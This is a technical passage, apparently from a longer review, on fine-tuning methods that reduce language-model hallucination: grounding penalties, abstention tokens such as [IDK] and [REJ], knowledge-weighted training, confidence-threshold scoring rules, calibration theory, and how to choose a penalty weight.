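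Their remedy is to make the worse answers more likely before penalising them, by running SFT on both answers in each pair and then applying DPO as usual. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one trained the normal way, winning about 47 per cent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. The judges rated general quality, so these results are little evidence of factual accuracy.

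A grounding penalty is simpler to apply to unsupported statements that the model already tends to make. The preference gate in *PRISM* does this by allowing a penalty only on the model's top choice. The penalty then can't make that choice more likely, but it can still move probability to a false runner-up.

Some of the false alternatives may come from fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT raised the probability of a training answer even when they paired it with another training question. A penalty on one birthplace could therefore move probability to a birthplace the model had learned for someone else.

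Later papers propose several ways to control the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes it to "easy negatives", wrong answers that produce a small loss but still a disproportionately large gradient. It treats the problem as a gradient that needs limiting rather than an inherent flaw in preference training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and favours a training method that seeks flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a simplified model to estimate which tokens would do harm before the update. These methods could make a penalty safer, but they give the model no information about what is true.

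*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of DPO's two parts, raising the probability of better answers and lowering that of worse ones. On prompts like those in the training set, raising the better answers mainly determined the model's final behaviour, while lowering the worse ones had no clear effect. On other kinds of prompt, lowering the worse answers did affect behaviour later in training. Negative training may therefore help a model generalise, even though it is a poor way to teach particular answers.

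### Refusing before the answer begins

The freed probability should often go to an admission of ignorance, but a penalty in the middle of a sentence can rarely move it there. After "She was born in", place names have nearly all the probability, and tokens that begin a refusal have almost none. The sentence could still continue "a town that the records do not name", but models seldom write this. The model chooses between answering and refusing several tokens earlier, and a penalty on the place name affects that choice only indirectly, through shared parameters.

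Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this earlier choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions and computed a margin just before the first token of the reply:

margin = logit of the likeliest token that starts an answer − logit of the likeliest token that starts a refusal

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81 per cent of the time on average, so the models had information about which questions to refuse. Even so, the margin was positive for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions, with averages for individual models ranging from 11 to 41 per cent.

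Nguyen and colleagues then identified parts of each network that push towards answering or refusing. Strengthening the parts that push towards refusing, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which the model leaned towards answering. A small separate classifier that used the activity of both kinds of part worked better, making decisions 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the margin. Turning the information into a refusal therefore seems to require either training aimed at that choice or a decision made outside the model.

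### A token for not knowing

One solution is to add an abstention token to the vocabulary and train the model to put probability on it. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a token, [IDK], during further pre-training on general text. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to SFT with a method called SEAL, whose token is [REJ].

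Ordinary SFT uses a target of 1 for the next token of the training answer and 0 for everything else. When the model's top choice is a different token, both methods move part of the target to the abstention token:

shift = τ × (1 − p_target / p_max)

Here p_target is the probability of the token in the training answer, p_max is the highest probability of any token, and τ caps the shift. Both groups set τ to 0.5. The token in the training answer keeps a target probability of 1 − shift.

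In the first worked example in the opening section, the true answer, Graz, had a probability of 0.05 and the top guess, Vienna, had 0.60. The shift is 0.5 × (1 − 0.05/0.60), or 0.458, which leaves Graz with a target of 0.542. For any cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability minus its target. The table assumes that [REJ] starts with a probability close to zero and that the shift is held fixed during the training step.

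| Token | Probability | Derivative, ordinary SFT | Derivative, shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (true) | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| Vienna | 0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Linz | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Salzburg | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| [REJ] | about 0 | 0 | −0.46 |

The shift roughly halves the push towards the unfamiliar answer and redirects the rest to [REJ]. The push against Vienna stays the same. Unlike a plain penalty, this loss moves the probability to a specific token, [REJ], which is not a factual claim.

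A model could lower this loss by predicting [REJ] too often. Both methods therefore add −log(1 − p([REJ])) at positions where the model's top choice matches the training answer. This is the unlikelihood loss again, applied to needless abstention instead of unsupported statements.

The shift shrinks as Graz's probability approaches that of the model's top choice, and disappears once Graz becomes the top choice. [REJ] cannot remain the top choice for long. For example, if Graz and [REJ] share all the probability, [REJ] leads only when it has more than half, but the cap keeps its target below half, so training lowers its probability until Graz leads. From then on, the model receives the ordinary loss for Graz and the extra term against [REJ], so with enough passes through the data it can learn the unfamiliar fact as firmly as under ordinary SFT. SEAL trains for three passes, which limits this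 learning. Any lasting benefit depends on the model learning to use [REJ] for other unfamiliar questions before it has memorised the training answers.

Neither method needs a fact-checker, because both get their training signal by comparing the model's prediction with the training answer. This comparison gives a rough estimate of the model's knowledge, based on a single prediction. A false training answer that the model already predicts receives the full ordinary loss. A harmless difference in wording can shift probability to [REJ], because the rule applies to every token in the answer, not only to facts.

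### What the abstention token achieved

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a billion tokens of general text and tested it on factual sentences with the last part missing. They measured precision, the share of attempted completions that were correct, and recall, the share of all sentences that the model completed correctly. They compared the token with two methods that leave the model unchanged. One accepts an answer only if its first token has a high enough probability. The other, semantic entropy, samples several answers and accepts one only if more than half of them mean the same thing.

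| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Probability threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| [IDK] training | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, [IDK] training raised precision by 20 points without lowering recall, but semantic entropy came close with no training. [IDK] had a clearer advantage on PopQA, where its precision was 9 points higher than semantic entropy's at the same recall. It also takes less compute to use, because it needs only one answer instead of several. The method failed on the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters), where recall collapsed.

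SEAL uses its token differently. In the main experiments the model never writes [REJ]. Beam search keeps eight candidate answers at a time and uses the probability of [REJ] to choose among them:

score = log P(answer) − average over tokens of log [1 / (1 − p([REJ]))]

Suppose two short answers have log probabilities of −2.0 and −2.4. If [REJ] has a probability of 0.5 at every position in the first and 0.1 in the second, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.11. The first answer then scores −2.69 and the second −2.51, so the search picks the second. The search can prefer a less probable answer when lower [REJ] probabilities suggest less uncertainty, but the model always answers.

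Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on questions and answers from Wikipedia, using 10,000 short answers and, separately, 2,000 long ones. The next table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, with FActScores (as percentages) for written biographies and the accuracy of short answers in the other two columns.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | FActScore | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.05 | 67.03 | 33.17 |
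| Ordinary SFT, greedy decoding | 24.95 | 64.09 | 32.30 |
| SEAL training, greedy decoding | 27.40 | 65.61 | 36.34 |
| SEAL training and decoding | 29.75 | 66.52 | 38.95 |

SFT lowered the FActScore on biographies by 8.10 points. The complete SEAL method recovered 4.80 of them, which left the model below its original score. On PopQA, the model trained with SEAL did better than the original.

Only part of the gain comes from the new training loss. With greedy decoding, SEAL training raised the FActScore by 2.45 points over SFT, and the special decoding added another 2.35. The split was similar for Mistral 7B, at 1.97 and 1.58 points. For Mistral Nemo, the largest model at 12 billion parameters, training added 0.13 points and decoding 1.03. On TriviaQA, Mistral Nemo scored slightly lower with SEAL training and no special decoding than with ordinary SFT, at 67.62 against 68.09.

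Part of the contribution from decoding may also come from beam search rather than the [REJ] penalty. SEAL used beam search, which can find answers that the baselines' greedy decoding misses. Huang and colleagues don't report testing the SFT model with beam search, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

They also measured where the probability went, using 500 PopQA questions rewritten so that the next token had to be the answer. On questions the model could answer, [REJ] had a probability below 0.1 in 75.2 per cent of cases. On questions it could not answer, [REJ] was among the three most probable tokens in 77.8 per cent of cases. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a token can rank third with a probability well below 0.1. Still, the pattern is good evidence that training moved probability as intended on new questions.

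*PRISM* re-tested SEAL without beam search, which removed the difference in search. The re-test used SEAL's training loss and applied the [REJ] penalty at each step. SEAL beat ordinary SFT on the factual average for one of three models.

| Model | SFT | SEAL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 72.96 | −1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 75.04 | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.47 | 71.42 | −0.05 |

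The only win came on Qwen3-8B, where ordinary SFT had an unusually low PopQA score. However, the re-test was less favourable to SEAL for reasons unrelated to beam search. The training data was general chat answers instead of Wikipedia facts, and two of the three tests supplied passages that often contained the answer. Both changes limit how much a method can help by trying to detect gaps in the model's own knowledge. The researchers who ran the re-test also had a competing method.

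### Training the model to write "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model on answers that admit ignorance. This requires deciding in advance which questions the model can't answer, but it lets the model treat each answer as a whole. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* argues that a token-by-token method such as SEAL forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal, because the model may abandon an answer halfway through.

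Its alternative, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, uses the knowledge score described earlier, the share of five sampled answers that are correct. Each example's loss is multiplied by

weight = (5 × knowledge score + 1) / 6

The weight is 1 for a question the model always answers correctly and 1/6 for one it never answers correctly. Training answers to questions it never answers correctly also end with a special "I don't know" token. In the Graz example, the 1/6 weight alone would cut the derivative for the true answer from −0.95 to −0.16, a larger reduction than SEAL's shift makes.

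The model still gives the false answer under this method. When asked where the host of a television programme was born, it replied "Glasgow, Scotland" and then added the token that marks uncertainty. Placing the token after the answer worked better than replacing the answer with it. Users can read the token as a warning, or a developer can suppress it and use the model normally.

The paper compared the method with R-Tuning, an earlier technique that sorts training questions into known and unknown and adds an expression of doubt to the unknown ones. Both started from Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison needs a baseline, because a model that is usually wrong will mostly flag wrong answers even if it flags at random. The third column below gives that baseline for knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, calculated from the model's accuracy.

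| Questions | Accuracy, SFT / knowledge-weighted | Wrong answers among random flags | Among R-Tuning flags | Among knowledge-weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 31.0% / 29.8% | 70% | 80.4% | 92.1% |
| MedQA (medical) | 20.4% / 18.5% | 82% | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| SciQ (science) | 62.7% / 62.6% | 37% | 47.6% | 78.3% |

R-Tuning's flags on medical questions were barely better than random. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning did clearly better on all three sets and flagged far fewer correct answers. Accuracy barely changed on SciQ and fell by one to two points on the other sets, so better flagging did not turn wrong answers into correct ones.

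Judging five sampled answers per question requires a known correct answer to the question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether a model's own uncertainty could replace those labels. They had each model answer factual questions before any fine-tuning and averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer. They then set the training target to "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest averages and to the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest.

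They compared this with the same procedure using correctness labels, on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The test set had 700 questions about people and things that did not appear in training. Llama 3.1 8B got 44.5 per cent of answers wrong before training. Of the questions it chose to answer after training, it got 14.9 per cent wrong when trained with labels and 16.4 per cent when trained without them. The difference was within the margin of error on all six models. This does not show that the methods are equal, because each model had only one training run and the two versions answered only roughly the same number of questions.

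The low error rates came with many refusals, and the label-free models answered 8 to 38 per cent of the questions. In a control experiment, giving the low-confidence questions more weight in ordinary training did not reduce hallucination, so extra practice on difficult questions cannot explain the improvement.

The method's main weakness is that it misses false answers the model gives confidently. In one breakdown, the model still answered 39 per cent of all questions wrongly, and for most of these (36 per cent of all questions) its confidence was too high for the method to flag. That breakdown must use a much looser threshold than the main comparison, where at most about 7 per cent of all questions received wrong answers. A grounding penalty penalizes confident false answers most heavily, but it needs an outside check to find them, which brings back the need for labels.

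### Better answers or better refusals?

A model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer errors, even if it chooses poorly which questions to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compared methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. They split the error rate among answered questions, which they call risk, into three parts:

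risk = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D

Here c is the coverage and r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the starting model gets 40 wrong. After training, the model declines 20 questions, including 15 that the starting model got wrong. Training also corrects a net six of the other answers. That leaves 40 − 15 − 6 = 19 errors among 80 answers, a risk of 24 per cent. Without the six corrections, the same refusals would give a risk of 31 per cent. If only the final risk were reported, the whole drop from 40 per cent would appear to come from learning when to refuse.

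Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. They compared it with the starting model plus a separate filter that withheld doubtful answers. With semantic entropy as the filter, 84.6 per cent of the withheld answers were wrong on average, compared with 84.3 per cent of those TruthRL declined, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from the other term, net corrections, which averaged about five per hundred answered questions.

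They therefore trained a model only to answer accurately and then added a filter. Their best filter overall was a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives error rates averaged over three models and three sets of questions. Each row compares error rates at the coverage of the method it names. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method.

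| Abstention training method | Its own error rate | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, no reward for abstaining | 26.93% | 31.29% | 26.04% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 22.55% |

The R-Tuning row matters most here because R-Tuning is a form of SFT. It did worse than filtering the starting model's answers, so at equal coverage it had no advantage to explain. TruthRL beat that filter, but on average it did slightly worse than the accuracy-trained model with a probe. That gap came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, since TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models.

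The filter also lets a developer change the coverage without retraining. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. But the probe needs answers labelled as right or wrong, and all the tests used short questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues did not include SEAL or a grounding penalty in the comparison. Either method could still improve the answers themselves, which is where TruthRL gained its advantage. A test would compare the method with ordinary SFT plus a filter, at the same coverage and with the same decoding.

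## How large the weight should be

A very small penalty weight λ leaves ordinary fine-tuning almost unchanged, while a very large one works against the training answers. Researchers usually pick λ by trying a few values, but you can work out a given value's effect on a single token from the algebra of the two losses.

### A ceiling on confidence

Suppose the token "Graz" receives both the ordinary loss and the unlikelihood penalty, and let b be the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss on that token. Its loss is

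loss = −log p − b × log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to the token's logit is (1 + b) × p − 1, which is zero when

p = 1 / (1 + b)

Training moves the probability of Graz toward this value from above or below, so the weight limits the model's confidence in the token.

| Weight b | Ceiling | Derivative at p = 0.60 | Derivative at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
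| 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.34 | +0.05 |
| 0.24 | 0.81 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 9 | 0.10 | +5.00 | +8.50 |

A weight of b = 0.1 reduces the upward push on a token with probability 0.60 only from 0.40 to 0.34. The model still learns the doubtful claim almost as fast as it would without the penalty, and the push turns downward only when the model is nearly certain.

The penalty limits how confident the model becomes, whereas giving doubtful tokens less weight in the ordinary loss only slows its approach to certainty. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that a non-negative weight can change how strongly the ordinary loss pushes a token's probability up, but cannot reverse the push. With a weight of 0.1, the loss −0.1 × log p is still lowest at p = 1. Apart from a constant factor, the combined loss is the same as training towards a target of 1/(1 + b) for Graz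 and leaving the model to divide the remaining probability. SEAL's τ also limits the target, but it assigns the rest to [REJ].

The ceiling exists only if the token stays in the ordinary loss. If a developer masks the token and keeps the penalty, nothing pushes the token's probability up, and the loss is lowest when that probability is zero. The formula gives the probability at which repeated training on one token would settle. But in a real run, each answer may appear only once, and updates from other answers change the same parameters.

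### Why the same λ can mean different things

The λ that a paper reports is usually not b. *PRISM* averages the ordinary loss over all answer tokens but averages the penalty over fact tokens only. It also multiplies the penalty on each token by the risk score of the token's sentence. For a single penalised token, this gives

b = λ × risk score × (all tokens / fact tokens)

If λ is 0.1, the risk score is 0.6 and one token in four belongs to a fact, then b is 0.1 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.81. This calculation follows from the method's formulas but does not appear in the paper. It ignores the gates, which can switch the penalty off before a token reaches its ceiling.

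The next table keeps the risk score at 0.6 and varies λ and the share of fact tokens.

| λ | Ceiling, half the tokens factual | Ceiling, a quarter factual | Ceiling, a tenth factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

A λ of 0.1 on data with few facts can set the same ceiling as a λ of 0.5 on data with many. *PRISM* reports 3.14 million fact spans in its training answers but not how many tokens they cover, so readers can't calculate its ceilings.

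The effective weight can also vary within one data set. If the program averages within each answer, as the formula does, a 200-token answer with five fact tokens has b = 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 and a ceiling of 0.29. An answer of the same length with 100 fact tokens has a ceiling of 0.89. The penalty would then be strongest on facts in answers that contain few of them, for no good reason. Averaging over large batches reduces this variation. Dividing both sums by the same number of tokens removes it, because b is then λ times the risk score.

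Weights from different papers are even harder to compare. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used weights of up to 1,000, which is 10,000 times the 0.1 that *PRISM* recommends. But they also multiplied the penalty on each word by

β = (frequency in the model's text) × log (frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text)

If a word makes up 5 per cent of the model's text and 4 per cent of human text, β is about 0.011. A weight of 1,000 then multiplies the penalty on that word by about 11, and a weight of 10 multiplies it by 0.11.

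### Five weights on one model

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five values of λ and tested each version on three factual and four general benchmarks. The general benchmarks were the MMLU exam, GSM8K (math word problems), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| Test | λ = 0 (ordinary SFT) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
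|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 94.53 | 92.64 | 95.03 | 94.54 | 94.54 |
| PopQA | 58.54 | 59.76 | 59.54 | 58.83 | 60.33 |
| TriviaQA | 68.95 | 68.55 | 68.90 | 68.06 | 67.44 |
| **Factual average** | 74.01 | 73.65 | 74.49 | 73.81 | 74.10 |
| MMLU | 76.19 | 75.11 | 76.93 | 74.86 | 73.12 |
| GSM8K | 85.14 | 85.44 | 86.20 | 86.81 | 86.05 |
| HumanEval | 79.27 | 82.93 | 81.71 | 79.88 | 81.71 |
| IFEval | 60.81 | 53.42 | 63.40 | 51.76 | 54.53 |
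| **General average** | 75.35 | 74.23 | 77.06 | 73.33 | 73.85 |

In their interpretation, a larger weight tends to improve factual performance but reduce general skills. They consider 0.1 the best balance.

The factual scores give this reading little support. The average falls, rises, falls and rises again as λ grows, and at λ = 1 it is only 0.09 points above ordinary SFT. The mean of the four runs with a penalty is 74.01, the same as ordinary SFT. At every weight, PopQA scores improved and TriviaQA scores got slightly worse.

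The general average tends to fall as λ rises, though not steadily. Its rank correlation with λ is −0.6, but five numbers in random order would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 35 per cent of the time. Most of the change comes from IFEval. Without it, the averages are 80.20, 81.16, 81.61, 80.52 and 80.29, so every penalised version scores slightly above ordinary SFT.

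The changes in IFEval are more likely to come from random variation between training runs than from the penalty. At λ = 0.01, the ceiling on most tokens is close to 1 and training hardly differs from ordinary SFT, yet the score drops by 7.4 points. At λ = 0.1, it is 2.6 points above the starting value. MMLU fits the trade-off better, falling from 76.93 to 74.86 and then to 73.12 as the weight rises from 0.1 to 1.

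*PRISM* also evaluates its recommended weight, 0.1, on the same benchmarks that provide its headline results, and it reports no separate tuning set. Picking the best of several noisy runs produces an apparent gain even when the weight has no effect. The five factual averages have a standard deviation of 0.32 points. If that were all noise, the best of four runs would beat the true average by about 0.33 points. The paper reports a gain of 0.48 points for this model. If Xu and colleagues chose 0.1 using this model and then applied it to the two larger ones, the gains on the larger models are free of this bias.

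### Older sweeps with clearer results

Li and colleagues found a smoother pattern in 2019, when they penalised words that their conversation model used too often, with weights from 1 to 1,000. The overlap score in the table measures how many words a reply shares with the human reply, from 0 to 1.

| Weight α | Share of common words | Perplexity | Overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.1% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
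| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 | 0.174 |

The penalty fully achieved its narrow aim at the largest weight, 1,000, where the model's share of common words almost exactly matched the 40.0 per cent found in human text. But when people compared conversations with the different models, they significantly preferred only those with weights of 10 and 100 to the model without a penalty.

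A penalty on repeated phrases showed a similar pattern in a separate test on long answers to questions. Repetition fell smoothly as the weight increased, and perplexity rose only at very high weights.

These experiments show that a moderate weight can work best, but not what weight would be moderate for a grounding penalty. Li and colleagues penalised overused words, which can be counted exactly and occur in almost every sentence. A grounding penalty relies on labels that are partly wrong, and its effect has to carry over from the training answers to different questions, so its results are likely to be noisier.

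The best balance may also depend on the model, so a weight tuned on a small model may be wrong for a larger one. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) trains models to stop inventing names of software packages, using one loss term that suppresses false names and another that reinforces real ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model, either term alone left the share of invented names at about 12 per cent, and combining them did better. On a 16-billion-parameter model, suppression produced nearly all the improvement.

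### A scoring rule for whole answers

Developers would not need these sweeps if theory could supply the right weight. The most promising candidate for such a theory is a rule for grading tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. They propose putting a confidence threshold t in each test's instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

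If q is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth giving at t = 0.5, where an error costs 1 point and the expected score is 0.20. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, the expected score is −0.60, and declining is better. (The paper itself lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which does not match its formula.)

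*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) notes that deducting λ points for an error implies a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A developer could therefore choose the penalty based on how much harm an error would do in real use, without sweeping over values.

The same number would mean something different as the weight of a token penalty. Suppose the scoring rule deducts 3 points for an error. The model should then answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. A token penalty with weight b = 3 instead gives "Graz" a ceiling of 0.25. If Vienna has half of the remaining probability, it becomes the most probable answer at 0.375. The model then names a different city instead of declining, as it would have under the scoring rule.

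The difference arises because the scoring rule compares answering with declining, which always scores zero, while a token loss in the middle of a sentence has no option to decline. The rule also depends on whether the model's own answer is right, whereas SFT uses a fixed answer that somebody else wrote. The probability the model gives each word of that answer reflects the choice of wording as well as the facts. Kalai and colleagues avoid the wording problem by judging only the model's final answer.

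Long answers cause another difficulty, because Kalai and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong if it contains at least one falsehood. A biography with 12 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, has a 54 per cent chance of being entirely right (0.95¹²). At t = 0.75, the model should decline to write it, although a reader might find it useful.

Applying the rule to each claim separately does not solve this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that replacing single claims with "I don't know" often makes an answer incoherent, because later steps rely on earlier ones. They therefore keep the full text and highlight the uncertain claims. Their data also lacked labels for individual claims, so they had to train on whether the final answer was right.

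### Training with the scoring rule

Even for whole answers, the rule has proved difficult to use in training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, giving a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt and setting the reward by the rule. The model declined to answer about as often at a low t as at a high one, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty.

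He and colleagues traced much of this failure to normalisation. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the training signals are +1 and −1. At t = 0.9 the rewards are 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1 and the ninefold penalty has no effect. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes were rare.

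Without the division, the signals at t = 0.9 become +5 and −5. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, reaching 99 points at t = 0.99, so a few questions can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a given t by a factor that shrinks at high thresholds. This factor scales every outcome equally, so the threshold for answering stays the same. They introduce it gradually, so the penalty is strong early in training and more stable later.

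With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base did respond to the threshold. When the target accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target.

The shortfall is unsurprising because the rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) states this assumption. For example, a model that is 90 per cent confident in its answers but gets only 60 per cent right will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.60 points per question.

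These results come from reinforcement learning, but the same caution applies to SFT. A developer can tell very little from a penalty's nominal weight without following it through every averaging and scaling step in the program.

One part of the rule does carry over to token losses in a limited way. Suppose a risk score of 0.4 really meant that the claim had a 60 per cent chance of being true. A developer might then want the ceiling on "Graz" to be 0.60, which requires

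b = risk / (1 − risk)

This has the same form as t/(1 − t), with the risk score in place of the threshold. For a risk of 0.4, b is 0.67. If a quarter of the tokens are factual, *PRISM* would reach b = 0.67 with a λ of about 0.42, while λ = 0.1 puts the ceiling at 0.86. However, risk scores from automatic judges are rarely accurate probabilities, and a model that gives Graz the right probability will still name the wrong city in some sampled answers.

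### Calibrated models and rare facts

That last problem is a general one. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated language model must produce some false statements about rare facts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem, which says, apart from small terms that vanish with enough data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

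Here a hallucination is a false statement. To measure miscalibration, one sorts all possible statements into bins by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each bin matches the bin's true total probability.

The reasoning starts with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of items that have not appeared. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. Nothing in the training text shows which of these dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements.

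Ordinary training tends to produce calibration of this kind. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gives its more probable statements too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to do so during training. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

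The theorem gives a reason to change the loss, because a model can go below the limit only if it is miscalibrated. It does not determine how large the change should be, and miscalibration alone does not make a model more truthful, since a model that is overconfident about false statements is also miscalibrated.

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Miao and Kearns tested whether deliberate miscalibration can reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned four small models on 10,000 invented biographies, controlling how often each one appeared. In the main experiment, 27.65 per cent of the facts appeared only once. For the last third of training, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples and left less probability for statements it was unsure of.

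In T5-Small, the share of false statements in freely written biographies dropped by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a person's birthday, stayed about where it had been before the repetition began. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, so lowering the hallucination rate meant losing that improvement.

The effect depended heavily on the type of model. T5 models use one network to read the input and another to write the output, while GPT-2 models use a single network, like most current language models. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition would help current models.

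Repeating examples moves probability towards statements that are known to be true, whereas a grounding penalty takes probability away from a doubtful statement without controlling where it goes. Part of the improvement from repetition probably came from the model writing about the repeated people more often, which would lower the share of false statements without helping the model answer questions about anyone else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too readily.

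The experiment shows that calibration need not be fixed, but it does not give a value for λ. Vempala told the online magazine IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next token during pre-training "might have other undesirable consequences". Researchers do not fully understand why next-token prediction with the standard loss works so well, he said, so changing it might reduce overall performance. The risk should be smaller in fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pre-training, and a grounding penalty covers only some of the tokens. It is still a good reason to start with a low weight and to test skills unrelated to facts.

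### A procedure for choosing the weight

Theory does not determine the weight, so developers have to find it by experiment. The following steps avoid the main weaknesses of the existing sweeps.

1. Divide both losses by the same number of tokens, so that b equals λ times the risk score. Then choose the weights to test by their ceilings. For a token with a typical risk score, ceilings of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 correspond to b = 0.05, 0.25 and 0.67. Include λ = 0 as a baseline.

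2. Before the full runs, check how many doubtful tokens the model already predicts with a probability above each ceiling. If there are very few, the penalty will mostly slow learning a little.

3. Set aside one group of questions for choosing the weight and another for the final result. The final group should include questions without supporting documents, because those show whether the model invents answers when it lacks knowledge.

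4. Train several times at each weight, including zero, with different random seeds. If the standard deviation of 0.32 points in the Qwen3-4B sweep is typical, it takes about four runs per weight to detect a half-point change in the factual average. The general average varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so four or five runs would reveal only a change of about two points.

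5. Run the random control described earlier, using the best setting and the same number of penalised tokens.

6. Decide in advance how large a drop in general skills is acceptable, and choose the smallest weight that gives a clear factual gain within that limit. If no weight beats zero by more than the variation between runs, leave the penalty out.

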